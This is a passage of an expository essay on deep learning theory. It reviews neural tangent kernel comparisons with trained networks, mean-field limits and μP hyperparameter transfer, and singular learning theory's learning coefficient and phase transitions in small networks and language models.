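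Their results on CIFAR-10 look more dramatic but are harder to interpret. Widened versions of VGG-11 and ResNet classified 89.7 and 91.0 per cent of test images correctly after ordinary training, compared with 61.7 and 56.7 per cent after lazy training. But the lazy versions classified only 61.0 and 55.0 per cent of their training images correctly. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, meaning that some eigenvalues were so small that errors in the corresponding directions had hardly shrunk by the end of training. The low test scores are therefore partly due to incomplete training, and they exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by freezing the features. Other linear methods with fixed features reached 82 to 84 per cent.

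### What the kernel predicts correctly

Within its limit, the theory answers the first of the five questions, whether training succeeds. Squared error is a convex function of the network's outputs, even when it is a complicated function of the weights. If the kernel's eigenvalues on the training data are all positive, every pattern of errors decays and the training loss goes to zero. Jacot and colleagues proved that the eigenvalues are positive for most nonlinear activation functions when the training inputs are distinct points on a sphere.

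Theorists can also predict the average test error if they know the kernel and the function to learn. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) does this for inputs with a large number d of coordinates. The target function can be split into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. If the inputs point evenly in all directions and the number of examples lies well between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), kernel regression learns all the parts up to degree ℓ and essentially nothing of higher degree.

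For example, let d be 1,000, and suppose that half of the target's variance is linear, 30 per cent quadratic and 20 per cent cubic. With 50,000 examples, kernel regression learns only the linear part, leaving an error of 50 per cent of the variance. With 50 million, it also learns the quadratic part, and the error drops to 20 per cent. This calculation predicts the error itself, which no generalization bound does. Simon and colleagues list kernel regression among the solvable settings of deep learning theory and compare such settings to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom in physics.

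The same calculation shows that kernels can't efficiently learn a single hidden unit, φ(w·x), with an unknown direction w, when φ is not a polynomial. Such a function has parts of arbitrarily high degree, so some error remains if the number of examples grows as a fixed power of d, however large the power. Ghorbani and colleagues cite a proof that gradient descent on a network with one hidden unit learns this target from about d log d examples, or roughly 7,000 when d is 1,000 if we ignore constant factors. The network in that proof benefits from having exactly the right form for the task, but it can also turn its unit toward w, which the kernel can't do.

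### Comparisons with trained networks

Whether this matters for photographs is a question for experiments, and the early ones gave mixed answers. The strongest image networks are convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small filters at every position in the image. Researchers had thought it infeasible to compute the exact kernel of such a network on all of CIFAR-10 when the network also uses pooling, which averages each filter's responses over the image. Arora and colleagues found an efficient algorithm. They then compared kernels with networks of the same design, leaving out data augmentation and other standard aids. The test accuracies, in per cent, were:

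| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97 | 64.47 | 63.81 | 70.47 |
| 4 | 60.20 | 65.52 | 80.93 | 75.93 |
| 6 | 64.11 | 66.03 | 83.75 | 76.73 |
| 11 | 69.48 | 65.90 | 82.92 | 77.43 |
| 21 | 75.57 | 64.09 | 83.30 | 77.08 |

The best kernel reached 77.43 per cent accuracy, 10 points above the previous record for a method of this kind, and the matching network was only about 5.5 points better. In shallow designs the kernel was often ahead, although the three-layer network without pooling did not fit all its training data. Pooling raised the kernel's accuracy by between 6 and 13 points, so part of the strength of convolutional networks comes from their design and remains when the features are fixed. However, without pooling, going from 3 to 21 layers raised the network's accuracy by more than 15 points but did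 not improve the kernel's.

In 2019, Arora and colleagues saw these numbers as both a success for the kernel and a warning. They called the kernels very powerful, but concluded that theories confined to this regime probably can't fully explain the success of neural networks.

Ghorbani and colleagues explained why kernels do so well on some image collections. The smooth, large-scale parts of a photograph account for most of the variation between images and also largely determine the label. When the inputs vary mainly along the directions that affect the label, the number of examples the kernel needs depends on an effective dimension much smaller than d. In their simulations, the target was a degree-four polynomial that depended on 16 of 1,024 dimensions. If the inputs vary strongly enough along those 16, the kernel needs on the order of 16⁴ examples, or about 65,000. If they vary equally in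 all directions, it needs on the order of 1,024⁴, or about a trillion.

They tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 60,000 small pictures of clothing, by adding noise to the fine detail. On the original pictures, a network with one hidden layer and the corresponding kernel had similar accuracy. As the noise increased, the kernel's accuracy fell much faster than the network's. The same happened on CIFAR-10 when they replaced the large-scale parts of the images with noise and left the fine detail intact. The accompanying theorem on networks is weaker than the experiments because it concerns the functions a network can represent and doesn't show that gradient descent finds them.

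Comparing methods at one dataset size can also mislead, because the better method may change as data are added. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore measured how fast the error falls as the dataset grows. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in realistic synthetic images and fitted power laws to the test error. The exponent was 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for its infinite-width kernel and 0.185 for the kernel computed from the finite network's starting weights. At these rates, halving the error takes about 10 times as much data for the network, 26 times for the infinite-width kernel and 42 times for the finite-network kernel. The ratio of each kernel's error to the network's therefore grows with the dataset.

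The network stayed ahead of the kernel when Vyas and colleagues changed the learning rate moderately, replaced small batches with the full dataset, or used widths of 16 and 1,024. But its exponent has to fall to the kernel's at some width, because the theorem guarantees that the two methods agree in the limit that theorists had solved. With 4,000 training images, the network's error fell at first as they widened it and then rose toward the kernel's, so it performed best at a moderate width. In a second task, deciding whether a digit in a photograph is odd or even, they could reach a width of 4,096 with 1,000 images, and the deterioration was stronger.

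With 64,000 training images, the network and its starting kernel behaved alike for about the first 140 batches, roughly half of one pass through the data. After that, the changing network's kernel improved steadily for the rest of the 32 passes studied, with no sign of the early slowdown that previous work had reported.

Regression on the same images, using the kernel computed from the network's final weights, closely matches the network's accuracy. In this sense a trained network still resembles a kernel method, but with a kernel learned from the data. The kernel also has to keep changing as the network trains on more data. When Vyas and colleagues froze it after training on 64,000 images and gave the regression more data, the exponent was only 0.097. They also found that the theory still didn't match the network after corrections that let the kernel change but held similar higher-order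 quantities fixed.

### Where training might still be nearly linear

The rough test for laziness suggests that the kernel is more likely to describe fine-tuning than training from scratch. To fine-tune a language model, engineers take one already trained on a huge amount of text and continue training it on a smaller, specialized dataset. The starting output is then often close to the target, so the first factor in the test is small. The weights may need to move so little that the linear formula holds, even though it failed badly during the original training.

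The kernel for fine-tuning would come from the gradient at the pretrained weights, so it would contain the features the model had learned. The experiments with dogs and horses give some indirect support. Vyas and colleagues extracted kernels from networks trained on between 1,000 and about a million images and used each one to fit just 500 images. The error was lower when the network had trained on more images, so the kernel does carry useful knowledge from one round of fitting to the next. But these were image networks, and the task stayed the same. Fine-tuning on a very different task or a large dataset could leave the linear regime, so one would have to check each case by training the linear approximation alongside the model.

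Even where the approximation works, it takes what the pretrained model has learned as given and predicts only what a little more training will change.

### What the programme lacked

The kernel theorems were correct, and within a year Arora and colleagues extended them to finite widths and unlimited training time. If proofs had been the bottleneck for predicting features, this should have helped, but the extended theorems still described networks whose features don't change during training. Vyas and colleagues point out that the equivalence between networks and kernels applies when the width is much greater than the number of training examples, while in nearly all practical networks it is much smaller.

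Experiments weren't the main bottleneck either, because they came quickly. Chizat and colleagues published the first version of their critique in December 2018, six months after the NTK paper, and it already included the simulations of small networks. The exact comparison on CIFAR-10 followed in April 2019. It took until 2020 to explain the conflicting results and until 2022 to show that the network and its infinite-width kernel improve at different rates, but by then the basic warning was several years old.

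Theorists could have seen much of the problem without experiments. The formula for the kernel contains no training data, so it can't describe features that depend on the data, and Jacot and colleagues had remarked that individual hidden units move less as the width grows. The example of the single hidden unit also proves that a fixed kernel can be extremely inefficient. But no theorem could show how much this limitation matters for photographs. It hardly matters for ordinary pictures of clothing, and nobody could have derived the 5.5-point gap on CIFAR-10 without a mathematical description of natural images.

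The programme's main problem was therefore conceptual. Theorists had to choose what to hold fixed as the width goes to infinity, and the choice that made the mathematics easiest removed feature learning, which they most wanted to explain. For networks with one hidden layer, a better choice was available in the same year. Chizat and colleagues note that dividing the output by the width m instead of √m gives the mean-field limit, in which the hidden units' weights still change during training.

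## Why has mean-field theory produced scaling rules and few predictions of features?

In *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2018), Mei, Montanari and Nguyen worked out how networks with one hidden layer train in the mean-field limit. Chizat and Bach, Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden, and Sirignano and Spiliopoulos did the same at about the same time. Extending the theory to deep networks gave engineers a good way to choose learning rates for large models. But theorists have rarely been able to use the theory to predict which features a network will learn from real data.

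### Two theories with one name

In physics, a mean-field theory replaces the many forces on a particle with one average force. Two lines of research on neural networks use the name, but they study different things.

The older line of work studies how signals pass through an untrained network. Poole and co-workers began it in 2016, and Schoenholz and co-workers soon extended it. Each unit in a wide random layer adds up many independent terms, so the totals follow a bell curve and one number, their variance, describes the whole layer. Theorists can then compute each layer's variance from that of the layer below. If units replace negative totals with zero and the random weights have variance σ²/m, where m is the number of inputs to each unit, each layer multiplies the variance by σ²/2. With σ² = 2, the variance stays the same at any depth. With σ² = 1.8, it drops by 10 per cent per layer and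 almost vanishes after 100 layers, while with σ² = 2.2 it grows about 14,000-fold over the same depth. In 2018 Xiao and co-workers used this approach to train convolutional networks with 10,000 layers.

Such calculations can predict whether training will get started, but they cover only the untrained network, so they can't describe learned features. The papers on networks with one hidden layer analyze training itself.

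### The flow of a population of units

The network in these papers is

f(x) = (1/m)[a₁φ(w₁·x) + … + aₘφ(wₘ·x)]

If every unit changes its response by δ in a helpful direction, the sum changes by mδ and the output by δ. To change the output by 1, the units must change their responses by about 1, however many there are. The gradient for a single unit's weights contains a factor of 1/m, so the learning rate must grow in proportion to m to compensate.

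Swapping two units leaves the output unchanged. All that matters is how the units are distributed over the possible settings θ = (a, w), and theorists can follow this distribution, ρ, instead of the individual units. The average squared error on fresh data is

R(ρ) = constant + 2 × (average of V(θ)) + (average of U(θ, θ′) over pairs)

where V(θ) = −E[y·aφ(w·x)], U(θ, θ′) = E[aφ(w·x)·a′φ(w′·x)], and E is the average over the data. V is low for units whose responses match the correct answers y, and U is high for pairs of units that respond alike. During training, each unit moves downhill on

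Ψ(θ; ρ) = V(θ) + average of U(θ, θ′) over all units θ′

It moves toward settings that help with the task and away from settings that the other units already cover. In the limit of infinite width and small steps, the distribution obeys

∂ρ/∂t = 2∇·(ρ∇Ψ)

This is like the equation for a fluid that runs down a slope and reshapes the slope as it moves. The error is a convex function of ρ, which would guarantee that training succeeds if units could jump to better settings. But units can only move continuously, so training can still get stuck.

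Mei and colleagues proved that a finite network stays close to this flow if its units far outnumber the weights in each unit, it takes small steps, and it sees each training example only once. However, their bound on the discrepancy grows exponentially with training time. If the exponential factor is 10 after some amount of training, it is 100 after twice that amount, and keeping the bound equally tight then requires about 100 times as many units.

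They solved the equation for some artificial tasks. In one, the inputs are Gaussian vectors with 320 coordinates, and the two classes differ only in how widely the inputs spread along 60 directions, which the network has to discover. Because of the symmetry, four numbers are enough to describe each unit: its output weight, its offset, and the lengths of the parts of its weight vector inside and outside the relevant directions. For a network with 800 units, the solution closely matched both the average size of the weights in the relevant directions and the error throughout training, including its long plateaus.

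The equation also predicts failures of training. In a related task, Mei and colleagues gave the units a nonlinear function that dips before it rises. Training reached a low error from one scale of starting weights and a high error from another, and the equation predicted both outcomes. They stress that none of these examples is realistic, but the first is a prediction of features, which the neural tangent kernel could not have made.

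### From one hidden layer to many

In a deep network, each unit takes input from every unit in the layer below through an m-by-m table of random weights. Copying the 1/m scaling into that layer shrinks the signal to almost nothing. If 10,000 units below contribute +1 or −1 at random, their sum is typically about 100. Dividing by √m gives a signal of about 1, but dividing by m gives 0.01, and three such layers reduce the signal to a millionth.

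Theorists soon proposed limits for deeper networks, for instance in *Mean Field Limit of the Learning Dynamics of Multilayer Neural Networks* (2019). But Yang and Hu point out that the earlier deep versions did not cover the random starting weights that engineers normally use (*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, 2020). Some covered much smaller weights, which leave the network stuck at its starting function. The usual starting weights are harder to analyze because training sends errors backwards through the same weights that carried the signal forwards. What a layer learns therefore depends on its own random starting weights, so theorists can't treat them as fresh random numbers at each step.

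Yang had developed a method for such problems, called Tensor Programs, which grew out of the work on signal propagation. The theorist writes the training run as a sequence of matrix multiplications and functions that act on each unit separately. Its Master Theorem then guarantees that, as the width goes to infinity with the number of training steps held fixed, the units in a layer behave like independent draws from a single distribution at every step. The theorem also gives a mechanical procedure for computing that distribution from the earlier ones.

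Yang and Hu used this method to classify how starting weights, multipliers and the learning rate can scale as powers of the width. Some scalings make the network blow up, and others leave its function unchanged during training. They proved that under every other scaling, either the features in the last hidden layer change in the infinite-width limit or training follows a fixed kernel. The default settings in PyTorch, a popular software library, lead to the kernel limit. With those settings, the learning rate has to shrink in inverse proportion to the width to avoid a blow-up, and at that rate the features do not change in the limit.

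They named one scaling the maximal update parameterization, or μP, because every layer changes as much as it can without diverging. With one hidden layer, μP is equivalent to the mean-field limit. They computed the μP limit for tasks that depend heavily on features, including Word2Vec, in which a network learns to place similar words close together. In the kernel limit, the representations of American cities and states were essentially random. In the μP limit, cities and states formed separate groups, and wider finite networks came closer to this result. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the classification to other network designs and to adaptive optimizers, which adjust the step size for each weight.

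*Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) derived the same limit using dynamical mean-field theory, a technique from statistical physics. It summarizes each layer mainly by two tables. One records how similar the layer's activity is for every pair of inputs at every pair of times, and the other does the same for the error signals that travel backwards. The tables determine how activity varies across units, and this variation in turn determines the tables. A computer can therefore find the tables by starting with a guess, sampling some units, recomputing the tables and repeating until they stop changing. Setting the strength of feature learning to zero gives the fixed kernel, and setting it to one gives Yang and Hu's limit.

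### The arithmetic behind μP

*Tensor Programs V* (2022) illustrates μP with a network so simple that ordinary algebra is enough. It has one input, one output and no nonlinear function:

f(x) = (v₁u₁ + … + vₘuₘ)x

In the standard setup, the u's start with a size of about 1 and the v's with a size of about 1/√m. One training step with a learning rate of 1 adds θu to v and θv to u, where θ is a number that depends on the error. The network then multiplies x by

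v·u + θ(u·u) + θ(v·v) + θ²(u·v)

u·u is a sum of m squares, so it is about m. With θ = 0.1, the second term is about 10 at width 100 and 1,000 at width 10,000, so a learning rate that suits a narrow network is much too large for a wide one.

Dividing the learning rate by m brings the second term back to θ. But v·v is only about 1, so the third term, which comes from changing the u's, falls to θ/m, and the lower layer hardly learns. In μP the v's start with a size of about 1/m, and the learning rate is 1/m for the v's and m for the u's. The second term is then (θ/m) × m = θ and the third is θm × (1/m) = θ, so both layers contribute equally at every width.

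Similar reasoning gives the rules for deep networks. Suppose an engineer trains with Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, and widens the network from 256 to 4,096 units, a factor of 16. Under μP the settings change as follows:

| Weights | Typical starting size | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Input layer | unchanged | unchanged |
| Hidden layers | divided by 4 | divided by 16 |
| Output layer | divided by 16 | divided by 16 |

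The standard setup divides the starting size by 4 in both the hidden and output layers and leaves all the learning rates alone.

### Tuning a small network to train a large one

Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that engineers choose before training. They usually find good values by trial and error, which is too expensive for models with billions of weights. If the best values don't change with width, engineers can find them on a small network and use them on a large one.

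*Tensor Programs V* first tests this on CIFAR-10. Between widths 256 and 8,192, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten under the standard setup but stayed nearly constant under μP. Wider networks also reached a lower training loss under μP, usually at every stage of training. Vyas and colleagues had found that under the kernel scaling, networks eventually got worse as they became wider.

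A translation experiment compared tuning a 40-million-weight model directly with tuning a version a quarter as wide and copying its settings to the full model under μP. Both methods used the same total computation. The median translation score across searches was 35.33 with the small version and 35.00 with direct tuning. The difference in reliability was larger, with 25th-percentile scores of 35.27 and 33.62, respectively. Copying the settings without μP made training diverge.

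They then tuned a model with 13 million weights and transferred the settings to BERT-large, a language model with 350 million weights. The test loss fell from 1.731 with the published settings to 1.683. Finally, they used a model with 40 million weights to tune a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. Tuning took 7 per cent as much compute as training the large model, and the validation loss was 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings.

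Part of the gain in the GPT-3 comparison may come from differences other than μP. The rerun mistakenly used a different form of attention, the component that lets a transformer combine information from different words. It also used 16-bit arithmetic, while numerical problems had forced the researchers to train the μP model in 32-bit. The evidence that the best learning rate stays the same as width changes is stronger, because it comes from controlled comparisons across many widths.

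Transfer had limits even in the original experiments. It doesn't work well for regularization settings such as dropout and weight decay, because their best values depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. For the same reason, it may fail when engineers fine-tune a model on a small dataset. The best starting scale did not carry over well between networks of different depths, and other settings carried over only in one of the two common transformer layouts. The small model also typically needed a width of at least 256 and at least 5,000 training steps.

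Depth remains a difficulty. To keep a very deep network stable, engineers can scale each layer's contribution by either 1/depth or 1/√depth. Simon and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dey and co-workers, which found that the two choices led transformers to qualitatively different solutions. They say it isn't yet clear which of the two large-depth limits matters more.

It is also unclear why transfer works so well at realistic widths. *Tensor Programs V* points out that the small network must be wide enough for its best learning rate to match the large network's, but its function must still be different, or there would be no reason to train the large one. The best learning rate must therefore stabilize at a much smaller width than the function does, and μP alone doesn't imply this. Simon and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025 by Noci, Ghosh and Hayou, among others, as a partial answer.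 This work suggests that a few statistics of the network's spectrum stabilize quickly with width and approximately determine the best settings.

### Why features are harder to predict than learning rates

The entries in the table for widening a network follow from how sums of m terms grow and don't depend on what the network is learning. They would be the same for photographs, poems or random labels. Simon and colleagues compare this kind of result to the Reynolds number, which engineers use to predict whether flow in a pipe will be turbulent without computing the path of the water.

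Features depend on the data. Applying Mei and colleagues' equation to photographs requires V and U, which are averages over photographs and their labels, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs and labels. A computer could estimate the averages from examples, but it would then have to find how a distribution over all of a unit's possible weights changes. For MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, that distribution has nearly 800 dimensions, too many for a grid. The obvious alternative, following a large sample of units, amounts to training a wide network and looking at the result.

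Bordelon and Pehlevan's method removes the weights from the problem, and the computation it requires grows much more slowly than for computing Yang and Hu's limit exactly, where it grows exponentially. But the method still uses very large tables, each with a row and a column for every combination of training example and time step. With 50,000 images and 100 time steps, each table has 5 million rows and 25 trillion entries, which take up about 100 terabytes at standard precision. Bordelon and Pehlevan also hold the number of examples fixed as the width goes to infinity, which is as unrealistic here as it was for the kernel. For deep networks without nonlinear functions, the equations simplify to matrix algebra, but such networks can compute only linear functions of their inputs.

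Theorists therefore get explicit answers mainly when they design the data themselves. A common choice is a Gaussian input x with a single-index target, y = g(s·x), which depends on x only through one hidden direction s. A multi-index target depends on a few such directions.

The simplest case has one hidden unit, with weights w of length 1. Suppose that the unit's nonlinear function and g are both the same Hermite polynomial of degree k, a type of polynomial suited to Gaussian inputs. Let q = w·s be the overlap between the unit's direction and the hidden one, so that q = 1 when the unit has found s. The average product of the unit's response and the target is then q^k, and training in small steps gives

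dq/dt = kq^(k−1)(1 − q²)

apart from a factor set by the learning rate. In 10,000 dimensions, a random starting direction has an overlap of about 0.01. If the overlap starts out positive, it reaches 0.5 after about 0.5 units of time for k = 1, 2 units for k = 2 and 33 units for k = 3. In a million dimensions, these times become roughly 0.5, 3 and 333.

This short equation predicts which feature the unit will learn and how the delay before learning it depends on the task. When k is 3 or more, it predicts a long plateau before the unit learns the feature. Larger solvable models predict more. Simon and colleagues cite proofs that networks' advantage over kernels in learning a single hidden unit extends to multi-index targets. Groups of units can also specialize in different features, and theorists can sometimes compute exactly how well the best possible learner would do.

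But the theorist put the direction s into the target, so the equation shows how quickly the network finds a direction the theorist already knew. Nobody has a list of the relevant directions for photographs of dogs, and the label seems unlikely to depend on just a few directions in pixel space. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that each solvable nonlinear model captures only part of what happens in training and that no unified framework has emerged.

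### How much credit does μP deserve?

In April 2026, a forum critic of deep learning theory partly changed their mind after a few days of reading. The critic had thought of μP as one brilliant person's achievement, but then learned how much Yang's work owed to earlier research on signal propagation. The field seemed to the critic to deserve more credit, because its results built on each other and experiments confirmed its predictions. The critic still thought it far from established that a theory would explain why trained networks generalize or which features they learn.

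A reader objected that μP just solves for the settings that keep a network's activity stable and is unlikely to lead to deeper understanding. The algebra for the linear network supports the objection, because it gives the main idea in a few lines without the Master Theorem. Engineers might also have found the rules by measuring the best settings at several widths and fitting power laws, as they do for the loss.

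They would have had to try different rules for different layers, though. *Tensor Programs V* describes earlier attempts to guess a large model's settings from a small one's as hit-or-miss. In its experiments, a very wide transformer with the standard setup did worse than the μP version even at its best overall learning rate, so a search over that one number would have missed the solution. μP does reveal little about features, but the theory played a larger role in finding the rules than the objection implies.

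### What mathematics added

The step from one hidden layer to many is the strongest case so far of mathematics being the bottleneck. By 2018 theorists had the right concept, which was a limit in which units keep moving, and simulations agreed with it. But they couldn't extend it to deep networks with ordinary starting weights. The Master Theorem made this possible, and within two years of Yang and Hu's paper the programme had a tested method for tuning large models.

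Yang and Hu also had to decide which scalings to compare, which was partly a conceptual step. Simon and colleagues credit Geiger and co-workers with finding, in 2020, that the smaller output scale works in networks of any depth. Even so, the Master Theorem made it possible to calculate the limit instead of guessing it.

The same mathematics has helped less with predicting features. Theorists have known for several years how to derive the infinite-width limit of almost any network, but for real data they still can't use it to predict what the network will learn without doing roughly as much work as training it. An automated theorem prover could solve more cases with Gaussian inputs, and it might explain why the best learning rate stabilizes at much smaller widths than the learned function does. For photographs or text, someone would first have to describe the data mathematically.

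## What does singular learning theory predict, and where is it stuck?

Singular learning theory analyzes neural networks at their actual size, whereas neural tangent kernel and mean-field theories simplify them by making them infinitely wide. Sumio Watanabe, who developed the theory from about 2001, studied statistical models, including neural networks, in which many parameter settings give exactly the same predictions. He found that the shape of the set of good settings governs how such models learn from data. In small networks, theorists can use his results to work out which of several solutions an idealized Bayesian learner will favor. But engineers train networks by gradient descent rather than Bayesian inference, and nobody has a list of solutions to compare for large networks.

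### Why counting weights fails

A hidden unit contributes aφ(w·x) to the network's output, where φ replaces negative totals with zero. Doubling w and halving a leaves this contribution unchanged. Swapping two units also leaves the output unchanged, and if a is zero, w can take any value without affecting it. The best settings of the weights therefore form lines and surfaces instead of a single point.

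Classical statistics assumes that a single setting of the parameters fits best and that the loss around it is shaped like a bowl. Then n examples pin each parameter down to within about 1/√n, so with d parameters the share of settings that remain plausible is about n^(−d/2). The standard penalty for complexity is minus the logarithm of that share, or (d/2) ln n. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with 1.65 million weights on 50,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, for which the penalty would be about 8.9 million nats. Perfect predictions on all the photographs would save only about 115,000 nats compared with guessing among the ten classes. By this count the network is far too complex for its data, yet it generalized well.

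The count is wrong because the data can't constrain a direction in parameter space along which the function stays the same. Statisticians call a model regular if different parameter settings always give different predictions and the data constrain every direction. They call any other model singular.

### The learning coefficient

Watanabe replaced the count with a measure of volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. In a bowl with d dimensions, this region's width in each direction is proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). Near a singular solution the volume can shrink much more slowly. For small ε it is

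V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(ln(1/ε))^(m−1)

where c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. In a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1.

The two-weight network f(x) = w₁w₂x shows how singular models differ from regular ones. If the correct answer is always zero and x² averages 1, the average squared error is K(w) = w₁²w₂². This is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the perfect settings form a cross. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, the share of settings with an error below ε is √ε·(1 + ½ln(1/ε)). In a regular model with K(w) = w₁² + w₂², only one setting is perfect, and the share is πε/4.

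| Tolerance ε | Regular model | w₁²w₂² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

Each time the tolerance falls by a factor of 100, the regular model's share falls by the same factor, so λ = 1. The singular model's share falls first by a factor of 5.9 and then by 7.1. This factor approaches 10, the square root of 100, so λ = 1/2. The logarithm slows the approach and gives m = 2.

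Algebra gives the same answer. If the loss is a product of even powers, such as u₁^(2k₁)u₂^(2k₂), λ is the smallest value of 1/(2k), and m is the number of variables with that value. Here both k's are 1, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Other losses first need a change of coordinates that turns them into such products, and the formula must account for how the change stretches volumes. Hironaka proved in 1964 that a suitable change always exists, but finding it for a realistic network is extremely hard.

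Watanabe's coefficient describes a whole model. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defined a version for the neighbourhood of one trained setting of the weights, so two solutions within the same network can have different coefficients. Roughly, if a solution's coefficient is λ, halving the allowed increase in loss around it means specifying its weights with λ more bits.

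### Trading loss against complexity

A Bayesian learner does not pick one setting of the weights. It starts with a prior probability distribution over all of them and multiplies each setting's probability by exp(−nL), where L is the setting's average loss on n examples. The rescaled result is the posterior distribution. A region's free energy, F, is minus the logarithm of its total probability before rescaling, so the region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior probability. Watanabe proved that for large n

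F = nL + λ ln n + smaller terms

where L is now the loss of the region's best setting and λ is its learning coefficient. The smaller terms include −(m − 1) ln ln n and a part that stays roughly constant as n grows.

Suppose one region has a loss of 0.11 and a coefficient of 10, while another has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 50. The second fits better, but its complexity term is larger by 40 ln n. Ignoring the smaller terms, the free energies with 10,000 examples are about 1,192 and 1,461, so nearly all the probability is in the simpler region. With 100,000 examples they are about 11,115 and 10,576, and nearly all the probability is in the better-fitting region. They are equal when n = 4,000 ln n, at about 42,600 examples. With 500 fewer examples, the simpler region is about 90 times as probable as the other, and with 500 more, the ratio is roughly reversed. Theorists call this abrupt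 switch between solutions a phase transition.

### Estimating the coefficient in real networks

Testing the theory on large networks requires a way to measure λ. Lau and colleagues start from the trained weights and take many small steps of gradient descent with added noise, plus a weak pull back towards the start. They then compute

estimated λ = (n / ln n) × (average loss along the way − loss at the start)

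A solution in a broad valley has a low estimate because its weights can move without raising the loss. With 50,000 examples, n / ln n is about 4,600, so a rise in loss of 0.01 gives an estimate of about 46.

They checked the method against exact coefficients that Aoyagi had independently derived for deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear function. In more than 500 randomly generated networks, with between about 1,000 and 100 million weights, the estimates closely matched the exact values. The largest networks had about 100 weights for every training example. Aoyagi's formula also shows that the coefficient tends to fall as such networks get deeper, even though they have more weights.

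Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image network, on CIFAR-10 and varied the learning rate, batch size and momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next). Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum went with lower estimates of the learning coefficient and higher test accuracy, even though most networks reached a training loss of zero. No theorem had implied this pattern, and nobody knows the true coefficients for ResNet18, so only the relative values mean much. The estimate tracks something related to generalization, as do several older measures of how flat the loss is around a solution.

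### Pentagons and hexagons

The theory's clearest prediction concerns a much smaller network. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a network that reproduces six input numbers after compressing them into two hidden units. Only one input is active at a time. The network assigns each input an arrow in the plane, and in good solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A hexagon has an arrow for all six inputs, while a pentagon represents five inputs well but not the sixth.

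The network has 18 parameters, 12 for the arrows and 6 offsets. Rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the loss, so only 17 directions matter near the hexagon, and the hexagon's learning coefficient is 17/2 = 8.5. Near the pentagon, the sixth arrow's two coordinates and its offset can also vary freely, which lowers the coefficient to 7. The hexagon has the lower loss, 0.0482 compared with 0.0687 for the pentagon. A Bayesian learner should therefore favor the pentagon when it has few examples and the hexagon when it has many.

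Chen and colleagues calculated from the free energy formula that the switch should come at about 600 examples. They then sampled from the posterior, using ten datasets at each size, and found the switch between 600 and 700. They had derived the coefficients by algebra instead of reading them off the samples, so the test could have failed, and the calculation counts as a prediction whichever part they did first. They are more cautious about smaller datasets, because below about 400 examples they often couldn't tell which polygon a sample belonged to.

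Chen and colleagues also trained the network by gradient descent on 1,000 examples, starting near four-sided solutions. The loss plateaued at the values calculated for the various polygons and dropped suddenly between plateaus, and the estimated coefficient rose at each drop. They proposed that every such jump during training has a Bayesian counterpart, a switch between the same two solutions as n grows. Their analysis supported this for all but two of the jumps they saw and was inconclusive for those two.

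But in the experiments, gradient descent never made the jump that the theory predicted most precisely, from the pentagon to the hexagon. With 1,000 examples the posterior already favors the hexagon, but a network that has settled into a pentagon may have to pass through much worse parameter settings to get there. The evidence for the proposed link between the two kinds of jump came from examining training runs after the fact.

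### From toy networks to language models

Researchers have since used these tools to study how structure forms inside language models during training, an approach they call developmental interpretability. Lau and colleagues report that Hoogland and co-workers used the estimated coefficient in 2024 to detect phase transitions as transformers acquired in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the text they are given. Researchers could use the estimate to tell when something was changing, but they had to look inside the network to find out what.

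A single number for the whole network reveals little about what it has learned, so later work uses susceptibilities. A susceptibility measures how strongly part of a network responds to a slight shift in the mix of training data, such as a little more computer code. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) groups pieces of text that produce similar responses in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. It reports 510 interpretable clusters, some for general patterns of language and others for quirks of the dataset. Just over half of the clusters match features found by sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into simpler parts. The rest could be structure that the autoencoders miss, or groupings that look meaningful only to the people who inspect them. The clusters remain coherent when researchers measure them with models of up to 1.4 billion weights. The paper describes in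 detail what trained models respond to, but the researchers interpreted the clusters after finding them.

*Patterning* (2026) uses susceptibilities in reverse, to decide how to change the training data. In a small language model, giving some of the data more or less weight, along a direction computed from the susceptibilities, made the induction circuit form earlier or later. This circuit continues a sequence by copying what followed the same word earlier in the text. The paper also steered training towards one of two algorithms for checking whether parentheses balance, by targeting the algorithms' learning coefficients.

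These interventions are stronger evidence than the clusters because the researchers chose them in advance to produce a particular effect. They also come closer than anything in the other programmes to controlling which algorithm a network learns. But the researchers already knew about the induction circuit and both parenthesis algorithms. Nobody has used the theory to predict an unknown algorithm and then found it in a language model.

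### Does gradient descent follow the posterior?

All of Watanabe's theorems concern Bayesian learning, which *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) describes as the best understood learning method for singular models. To apply the free energy formula to ordinary training, theorists must also assume that gradient descent finds solutions that the posterior favors, as *Patterning* states in a footnote.

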